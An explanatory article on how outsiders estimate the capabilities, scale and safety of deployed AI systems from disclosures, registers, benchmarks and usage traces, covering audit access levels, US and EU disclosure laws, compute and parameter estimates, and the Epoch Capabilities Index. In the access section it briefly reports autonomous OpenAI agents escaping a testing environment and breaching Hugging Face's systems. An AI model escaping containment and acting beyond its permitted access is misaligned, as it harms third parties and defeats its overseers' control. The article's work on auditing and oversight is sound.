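# Inferring the safety of deployed AI systems from public disclosures and usage data

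## What outsiders can see of a deployed AI system

Inferring the safety of an AI system from public evidence means estimating what the system can do, and how often it goes wrong, without access to its inner workings or the company's private records. Hospitals choosing software do this, as do insurers, journalists, regulators and academic researchers. They use what developers publish, official lists, test results and the traces people leave when they use the system. Very little of this material measures safety directly, so each estimate depends on reasoning from what outsiders can see to what they can't, and that reasoning can fail in fairly well-known ways.

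### Models and deployed systems

A model is a large file of numbers that training has tuned on data, and it turns an input into an output. A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. The file does nothing on its own, so someone has to build a product around it.

A deployed AI system is a model together with everything built around it. For the help chat on its website, for example, an airline rents a language model from a developer and adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the passenger never sees, which might confine the conversation to bookings), filters that block abusive messages, a tool for looking up reservations, routing that sends easy questions to a cheaper model, and the chat window. A software firm may rent the same model and give it tools to write and delete files on a programmer's computer, in which case the two products have little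 in common besides the model. If the airline's chat quotes a refund rule that lapsed last year, the cause may be an old web page that the system looked up rather than a fault in the model.

A system can be riskier or safer than its model alone suggests, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside a system that chains many tool calls together, while strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities at low risk. They call judging the whole system by one part "abstraction error". This error is easy to make from public evidence, because test results are usually published under a model's name, while the public uses a system, whose parts may also change after release.

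### Four properties and four kinds of evidence

People who judge a deployed system mostly want to know what it can do, how widely people use it, what safeguards it has and how often it fails. Each answer affects how much the others matter. A fault that appears once in a million conversations will occur about 50 times a day in a system that handles 50 million conversations daily. Whether those 50 cases matter depends on what the system can do and on its safeguards.

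There are four kinds of public evidence. Disclosures are whatever a developer or deployer publishes about its system, voluntarily or because the law requires it. The best known is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish periodic risk reports, which give evidence-based arguments about how dangerous their models are. Registers are public lists of AI systems or their makers, usually because the law requires them to be listed. Benchmark reports give scores on standard sets of test questions or tasks. Usage traces are records left by people's use of a system, such as conversations shared online or code the system wrote.

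Some of these kinds of evidence bear on more than one of the four properties. A system card may contain both capability scores and refusal rates, and a collection of shared conversations can provide evidence about both spread and failure.

### Levels of access

How much access outsiders need depends on what they are trying to find out. A researcher who suspects unlawful discrimination may need only a system's inputs and outputs, according to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report from the US telecommunications agency. Assessing what a thief could do with a stolen model requires access much closer to what the thief would have.

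*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the usual terms for access from software testing and adds its own term, "outside-the-box", for company records. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) matches levels of access to the people who typically have them. The table combines the two, with readers who have only documents at the top.

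| Access | What the auditor can do | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Read what developers, registers and other outsiders publish | Anyone |
| Black-box | Send inputs to the system and study the outputs | Users, outside researchers, civil society groups |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each output | Trusted third-party auditors, regulators |
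| White-box | See all the model's numbers and intermediate calculations, and retrain it | The developer's own teams, sometimes regulators |
| Outside-the-box | Read training data, source code, logs and internal test results | The developer's own teams; outsiders rarely |

Someone who can only send queries sees only the combined behaviour of the system's parts. When the airline's chat declines a request, the refusal may come from the model's training, the system prompt or a filter, and the reply seldom shows which. Casper and colleagues count this among the limits of black-box access. They also stress that no auditor can try every possible input, so unusual failures go unnoticed. With white-box access, an auditor can search for failures systematically by following the model's internal calculations, and can retrain the model to see whether it has hidden harmful abilities. Company records let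 the auditor trace a problem back to the data or to a decision someone made.

What outside testers can learn depends on information and time as well as depth of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate factors. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers who must wait for the public product face two more problems. Its filters can hide the upper limit of what the model can do, and its query caps may keep them from collecting enough answers for a reliable statistic.

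In practice, outsiders get less access than the table suggests. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, while a few got earlier or greater access. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest takes some weeks and already requires limited non-public information, so a judgement based on public evidence alone falls below it. The highest would rule out deliberate deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry it out. By November 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) described a small group of evaluators embedded in companies with significant access, and a large group of more independent auditors with little access.

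Outsiders may get only limited access even after a serious incident. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report.

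Companies have reasons to limit outside access. It can expose trade secrets and personal data, and some details, such as how a developer thinks someone might misuse a model to make a weapon, would help people who want to cause harm. Researchers who collect data in violation of a product's terms of service risk legal claims, which NTIA lists alongside the security and privacy risks. A clinic or school buying an AI product would rarely have the staff to examine the model's internals, even if the developer offered access. Most people making decisions about AI systems therefore have to rely on public evidence.

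How much limited access handicaps outsiders depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues ran simulated audits in which they varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the computing power of the auditor's own tools. More queries and more computing power helped more than deeper access did in measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Depth of access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answers for false ones. In catching lies by language models, access to a single layer of the model's internal calculations gave most of the benefit that access could bring. The first two experiments used small classifiers trained for the purpose, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to commercial systems. Still, it is plausible that an outsider with many observations can assess a system's average behaviour well but is much worse placed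 to tell whether someone has doctored the observations.

### Target, proxy, assumption, error

To draw inferences from public evidence, outsiders use a quantity they can observe, the proxy, to estimate the quantity they want to know, the target. The estimate relies on an assumption about how the two are related, and its error is the difference between the estimate and the target's true value.

Goyal and colleagues formalize much the same structure. The auditor wants to know an attribute ψ, has information S, and applies a procedure h to get an estimate ψ̂ = h(S). The audit is good if ψ̂ is close to ψ. In their fairness experiment, ψ was the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. They had built the 1,650 classifiers themselves and knew every gap, so they could adjust h on some classifiers and measure its error on others. Someone judging a commercial system doesn't know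 the true value of ψ and has to choose h by assumption instead, so that assumption deserves more suspicion than any other part of the estimate.

Suppose a restaurant serves 10,000 meals in a year, each to a different diner. Of those diners, 205 review it online, and six of them complain of food poisoning. The target is the share of meals that make someone ill. The proxy is the share of reviews that mention illness, which is 6 out of 205, or 2.9%. Anyone who takes 2.9% as the answer assumes that ill and well diners are equally likely to write a review.

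They probably are not. Say that one ill diner in five writes a review and one well diner in fifty. Six complaints then stand for 30 ill diners, and the true rate is 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. The first estimate was about ten times too high. In general, if p is the true rate of illness, a the chance that an ill diner writes and b the chance that a well diner writes, then

share of reviews that mention illness = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

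and this share equals p only when a and b are equal (leaving aside the cases where nobody or everybody falls ill). The distortion is an instance of selection bias: error that arises because the cases seen differ systematically from those not seen. It can run the other way too. If the owner picks which reviews to display, the estimate will come out too low, and a developer that chooses which test results to print has similar incentives.

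Chance adds a different sort of error. With an average of six complaints a year, anything from two to eleven in a given year would be unremarkable. More data reduces this error but not selection bias. Ten times as many reviews from the same unrepresentative group would make the estimate look more precise without correcting the bias.

The number of meals matters as much as the number of complaints. A second restaurant with 12 complaints and 100,000 meals has twice as many complaints as the first but, if sick diners at both are equally likely to complain, one fifth of the illness rate. The number of meals is the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. Exposure is the denominator of any failure rate, and outsiders often lack this figure for AI systems.

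How often a test's warnings are right depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the problem is in the whole population. Suppose that 50 of a city's 1,000 restaurants have dirty kitchens, and that a newspaper flags every restaurant with two or more complaints of illness. If this rule flags 80% of the dirty kitchens and 10% of the clean ones, the newspaper will flag 40 dirty restaurants and 95 clean ones, so fewer than a third of its accusations will be right. In a city where half the kitchens are dirty, the same rule with the same error rates would be right eight times in nine.

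An inside check compares an outsider's estimate about an AI system with facts that the company later discloses or that someone with access has seen. Such checks are rare, but they can show how far off the estimates were, and they are the best guide to which assumptions hold.

### What the law makes developers publish

Until recently, nearly all disclosure by AI developers in the United States was voluntary, but three states now require some of it. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine records in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Frontier developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year count as "large" and have further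 duties.

The law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this can serve as the report. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident, so a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice would not count. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the nature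 of each redaction as far as they safely can.

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to name their main owners and contacts in a statement filed with a new state office. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

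Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the version the state senate passed, the auditor sees the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

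All three laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. The public cannot read these reports, but will get anonymised yearly totals from 2027 in California and from 2028 in New York. The definition of an incident is narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach of Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53.

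These duties fall on the companies that train the largest models. An airline that builds a help chat on a rented model has no duties to the public under any of the three laws. The transparency report doesn't have to state how much computation went into training, although that number determines whether SB 53 applies, so outsiders currently have to estimate it. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

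## Estimating training compute and model size from published facts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it from the model's size, the amount of training text, the chips used or, if they have nothing better, test scores.

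Researchers estimate training compute partly because it is a rough guide to what a model can do. Within one family of models, test scores rise fairly predictably with compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group's database of AI models, says the link is looser between families because they differ in their data and training methods. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared the sizes of 30 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Size, one of the main components of compute, accounted for only about half of the variation in scores. Among models of equal size, scores rose by about two percentage points with each month of later release. Longer training may explain some of that rise, but better methods also contribute, and a compute figure doesn't capture them.

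### The European threshold

Compute also triggers legal duties in the European Union, whose AI Act has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the EU threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess the risks, test the model adversarially, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission's AI Office, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). An amendment in July 2026 delayed other parts of the AI Act but not these duties, according to the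 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Some open-weight models already exceed the threshold. The German trade magazine Digital Magazin reports in *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* that the Austrian regulator RTR puts the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these rules let developers use any estimation method, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines describe two methods: counting operations from the model's design and tracking chip use.

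By law, developers must count more compute than the main training run uses. If a developer has a model write 100 practice texts and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the texts are publicly accessible. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) counts too. Developers don't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of reward models, which score another model's outputs during training. Outsiders can see very little of the compute beyond the main run, so their estimates usually cover only that run and may be well below the legal total.

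### Three ways to estimate compute

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the facts to do so. For a language model, the usual approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the word pieces in its training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, or about six in total. Text used twice counts twice. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes an estimated 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

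The word "active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts. Their parameters are divided into blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch AI counts only the parameters that a token uses. In a dense model, which has no experts, every parameter is active.

The hardware method starts from the chips:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

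Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's documentation. Utilisation is the share of that speed that chips achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For example, OpenAI disclosed that it trained the largest version of ImageGPT, an image model, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI assumed a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 30%, which gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Utilisation is usually guessed in this way, which is the main reason to prefer operation counts.

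When a developer publishes neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score on each curve and combines the results with anything known about the developer's resources. Repeating the estimate with some of the scores left out shows how stable it is. The method assumes that the unknown model needed about as much compute to reach a given score as the models used to fit the curve. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore used only models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. A developer that has found a more efficient training method will still appear to have used more compute than it did.

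Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence grades, each meant to represent a 90% interval. The grade reflects whichever is least certain of compute, parameter count and training data size.

| Grade | True value should lie within | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Reported figures, or one modest assumption such as utilisation |
| Likely | 10 times either way | Further ambiguity, such as an unreported number format |
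| Speculative | About 31 times either way | Plausible ranges for unreported training time and hardware |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is in the Speculative group because Epoch AI had only second-hand reports from which to make rough estimates of the hardware and the length of training. Outsiders can't easily apply legal thresholds to estimates this uncertain. A Speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an interval from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, so the model could be far below the EU's threshold or well above California's. Even with a Confident estimate, outsiders can't tell which side of the EU threshold a model is on if the estimate is between about 3.3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

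### DeepSeek-V3, calculated twice

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test case because its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, published the facts that both methods need. According to the technical report of December 2024, the model has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

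The main training run took 2.664 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of work, 989 trillion operations per second in the common 16-bit number format. At full speed the chips would have performed

2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10^12) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

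The two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%, which is within the normal range. Using only the chip-hours and assuming 30–50% utilisation would give an estimate of 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Two easy mistakes would have made the estimate too high. Using all 671 billion parameters instead of the active ones gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would put the model far above the EU threshold. The second mistake is to apply the usual 30–50% utilisation to the chip's peak speed in the 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic. That peak is twice as high, and DeepSeek reached only about 17% of it, so the resulting estimate of 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is up to nearly three times too high.

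The comparison is also a modest check on DeepSeek's honesty. If the company had reported only a quarter of the chip-hours, the implied utilisation would have been about 70% even at the 8-bit speed, and readers would have had good reason to doubt the figure. They would not have noticed if the company had understated the hours by a fifth.

The same technical report is the source of a widely repeated cost figure. DeepSeek multiplied its total of 2.788 million chip-hours, including later stages of training, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. It stated that this estimate covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The estimate also excluded salaries, failed attempts and the purchase of the chips. When DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025, many commentators nevertheless quoted the figure as the cost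 of developing the company's AI, and some quoted it as the cost of R1 itself. They compared it with what American companies were spending on whole research programmes and data centres.

### Guessing the size of closed models

The companies behind the most widely used models don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can't count operations without first guessing the model's size. One way to estimate size is from the price and speed of the service, since a larger model needs more computation for each token and so tends to cost more and answer more slowly.

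Suppose a company charges $1 per million tokens and pays $2 an hour for each chip. To avoid a loss, it can use at most half an hour of one chip's time per million tokens. On an H100 running at 30% of its peak speed, that allows about 5.3 × 10^11 operations per token. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the model can have at most about 270 billion active parameters. If the chip runs at only 10% of its peak speed, the limit falls to 90 billion, and if half the price is also profit, it falls to 45 billion. Li puts the error of such estimates at a factor of two or more, because outsiders don't know the hardware, the serving software or how many users' requests the company processes together. Price and speed also mainly indicate the number of active parameters, and the total in a mixture-of-experts model may be many times larger.

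Several researchers have instead tried to estimate a model's size from how much it remembers. A model must have stored an obscure museum's founding year to recall it, whereas it can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem. Experiments suggest that models hold about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should be larger. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall rose steadily with the logarithm of size across 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. But Llama models consistently did better than the trend and Google's Gemma models worse, so a developer's choice of data or training method can make a model look larger or smaller than it is.

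Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested open-weight models of known size on them. In the current version of the work, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. Li uses this relationship to estimate a closed model's size from its score. To test the method, Li left out each of 93 open models in turn and estimated its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72% of them and within a factor of three for 86%. The largest error was for an Nvidia model with 70 billion parameters, which the method estimated at about 490 billion.

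The first version, from April 2026, drew wide attention for estimating that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found two problems. First, Li subtracted points for wrong answers and wrote that scores could fall below zero, but the code set negative scores in each tier to zero. Small models guess a lot, so this raised their scores and flattened the trend line of score against size, which made a given lead in score imply a much bigger lead in size. Second, 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

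Li accepted the criticism and recalculated the figure under ten combinations of settings. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and Li conceded that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. Fit to the open models isn't enough to choose between settings. Sturb and LawrenceC tried a milder penalty for wrong answers, which fitted the open models even better but gave sizes for closed models that they thought were too low. Li's revised version has no penalty and drops 89 faulty questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

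Refusals also make model size harder to estimate, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and refused 85% of the questions in one of the harder tiers, compared with 15% for the older model. Anthropic is much more likely to have trained the newer model to be more cautious than to have made it some 22 times smaller, which is the size difference that a 21.5-point gap corresponds to on Li's trend line. Li therefore treats estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

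Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tested models on texts that almost every model has seen, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, rather than on obscure facts. Nikolić prompted each model with passages of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 texts and had it supply the next word, then combined the results into a single score and fitted a curve of size against score for 19 dense open models. When Nikolić refitted the curve with each model left out in turn, the estimate for the omitted model was always within a factor of two of its true size.

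For closed models, which may be mixtures of experts, he claimed only a lower bound on size. He took half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense open model that the closed model clearly beat, whichever was higher. He tried this on 16 open mixtures of experts. None of the bounds exceeded the true size, but some were very loose. One model with a trillion parameters got a bound of 111 billion.

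The two methods give these results for four closed models (B stands for billion parameters and T for trillion):

| Model | Li's estimate and 90% interval | Nikolić's curve estimate | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2T (0.68–6.9T) | 122B | 111B |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1T (0.33–3.4T) | 163B | 111B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6T (0.50–5.1T) | 866B | 433B |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766B (240B–2.5T) | 563B | 405B |

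The central estimates are within a factor of two of each other for both Anthropic models but differ by a factor of 18 for GPT-4.1. Nikolić's figures are bounds, so the estimates don't strictly contradict each other. But the curve's worst underestimate among the 16 open mixtures of experts was about fivefold, and an error of that size would put GPT-4.1 at roughly 620 billion parameters, still below the bottom of Li's interval. Something other than size probably affects OpenAI's scores on at least one of the tests. Nikolić warns, for example, that a model would look too small if its developer had trained it not to reproduce well-known texts.

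Li's estimates can be checked against one figure from inside a company. In November 2025 Elon Musk told an investment conference that Grok 5, from his company xAI, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for each older model. Li estimates 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4, which is about a third too low, but 3 trillion is well within both intervals. The intervals span a factor of ten, so this was an easy test. Still, the result suggests that the method can get the order of magnitude right for a closed model, which is about as much as Li now claims for it.

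### What the estimates miss

These calculations increasingly miss compute used for reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. The model writes the text of these attempts itself, so they don't appear in the published number of training tokens. The omission hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, because only about 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours were used after the main run and the extension to longer texts that followed it.

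Training a model heavily on its own attempts can add a lot of compute. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. If a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 wrote 10 trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trained it on half of them, that would add about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half the compute of the main training run. Outsiders seldom know how many attempts a model made. If the developer published chip-hours, they would include this work, but chips usually run well below their normal training utilisation when they generate text.

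Distillation makes training compute a weaker guide to capability. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains some of the large one's ability with much less compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small one's total, but the compute used to generate private training data with it does. A distilled model with 20 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training, about an eighth of the EU threshold, even if the large model was far above it.

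Developers also don't always disclose which products come from separate training runs. A new version number may mean a new model or a light update of the old one, and the difference in compute can be enormous. Li compared models' wrong answers to obscure questions, on the theory that two models trained separately will rarely make the same mistake. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to fewer than one in ten of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that OpenAI trained them separately. With so few questions and no confirmation from OpenAI, this is only a hint. The method also can't detect training runs that never lead to a public product, because there are no answers to compare.

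Researchers also can't use compute estimates based on benchmark scores to study how those scores depend on compute. If someone estimates a model's compute from a curve relating scores to compute, the model will fall close to that curve whatever its true compute was. Enough such models in a dataset will make the relationship look stronger than it is. Epoch AI therefore advises researchers to exclude these estimates, and its database records the method behind each estimate so that they can. A regulator would have much the same problem, because the EU's threshold treats compute as a sign of capability that doesn't depend on test results, and an estimate derived from test results does depend on them.

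## Estimating capability from published benchmark scores

Published benchmark scores are the most plentiful public evidence of what AI models can do, but they are hard to compare because there are dozens of widely used tests and most models have taken only a few. Tests also saturate when the best models all score near the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult maths problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (attacks on software). A better model could hardly score higher on any of the three. Hard tests are similarly uninformative about weak models, since a bad model and a terrible one will both score about zero.

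In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to put these scores on one scale. They assumed that each model has a single capability rating and each benchmark a single difficulty rating, much like the ratings of chess players. Using only existing scores, they linked around 40 benchmarks and estimated the capability of around 200 models. Google DeepMind researchers worked on the paper and funded it, so a company whose models are ranked helped design the ranking. Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

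### How the index works

The index rests on one formula:

expected score = logistic(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and traces an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability around that point. A benchmark with a shallow slope can separate models over a wider range of capability than one with a steep slope, which goes quickly from nearly impossible to nearly solved.

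Starting with only the scores, a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best explain them. A benchmark gets a high difficulty if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it. Because the computer estimates all these values together, a model's capability estimate can shift slightly when other models get new results. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores before it gives a model a general index value.

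The formula doesn't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore fixed two points, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Differences on this scale are meaningful, but its zero is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius.

It is hard to tell what a model can do from an index value of 155 alone. One rough way to interpret the value is to convert it to the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

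### Two models with no test in common

Suppose model A has a score only on test P, model B has a score only on test Q, and model C has scores on both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1 per index point.

| Model | Test P | Test Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | Not taken |
| B | Not taken | 50% |
| C | 80% | 30% |

Rearranged, the formula gives capability − difficulty = ln(s / (1 − s)) / slope, where s is the score as a fraction. When two models have taken the same test, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. On test P, A is (1.39 − 0.41) / 0.1, or about 9.8 points, below C. On test Q, B is (0 + 0.85) / 0.1, or about 8.5 points, above C. B is therefore about 18 points more capable than A, even though A's only score is higher than B's.

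The same numbers predict the missing scores. A should get about 14% on test Q, and B about 90% on test P.

If each test has 100 questions, sampling error alone gives the 18-point gap a 95% interval of about 10 to 27 points. The gap also depends on the slopes, and would be 14 points if test Q's slope were 0.2. One shared model isn't enough to estimate the slopes, so the real index needs many models that have taken overlapping sets of tests.

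### The Bayesian version

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes instead of one best set. If one model is ahead of another in 90% of those sets, it has a 90% chance of being more capable, provided the formula is right. Separate error ranges for the two models can't give this figure, because the models share some of their errors. For instance, if the fit underestimates how hard a test is, it will underrate both models that took it.

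Under the formula, no finite capability produces an expected score of 100%, so statisticians often "clip" a perfect score to something slightly lower before fitting. With a slope of 0.1, clipping to 99% puts a model 46 points above the test's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9% puts it 69 points above. The model's other scores pull the estimate back towards the capability they imply, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reported that the choice of clipping value still affects the new index. The choice will matter more as models get perfect scores on more tests.

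### Predicting one test from others

Anyone who knows a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty and slope can predict the model's score before running the test. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a similar method. It condenses the standard test scores of about 100 public models into a few underlying capability measures, then fits S-shaped curves relating those measures to performance on other tasks. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted how stronger ones would do, including GPT-4's results on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps using tools.

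Predictions about future models are harder, because the forecaster also has to guess how capable those models will be. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., February 2025) predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that agents with only basic tools and prompting would solve 54%. The best score reported by a leading developer by then was about 81%, for Claude Opus 4.5, so the first forecast was about six points too high. The second was about 20 points too low, since the same model solved about 74% with a deliberately minimal set of tools. The paper had warned that its method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer.

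Some developers now publish their own index. Since Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's system cards have included a version of the Epoch index that adds results from internal benchmarks, but Anthropic publishes the values only as points on a graph. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reads the values off the graph and converts them into predictions of METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. If five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, misreading the graph by one point changes the prediction by about 15%. Outsiders can't bound the error from the internal benchmarks in a similar way because they can't see the questions or rerun the tests.

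Capability estimates also show how quickly compute thresholds go out of date. Ho and colleagues combined their estimates with data on training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, using about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a year later. This calculation requires compute figures from sources other than benchmark scores.

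### Is one number enough?

If capability is a single number, the more capable of two models should have the higher expected score on every test. Real models often break this rule. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models of September 2026, using only tests run under comparable conditions. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
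|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench (automating business processes) | 41.4% | 31.4% |
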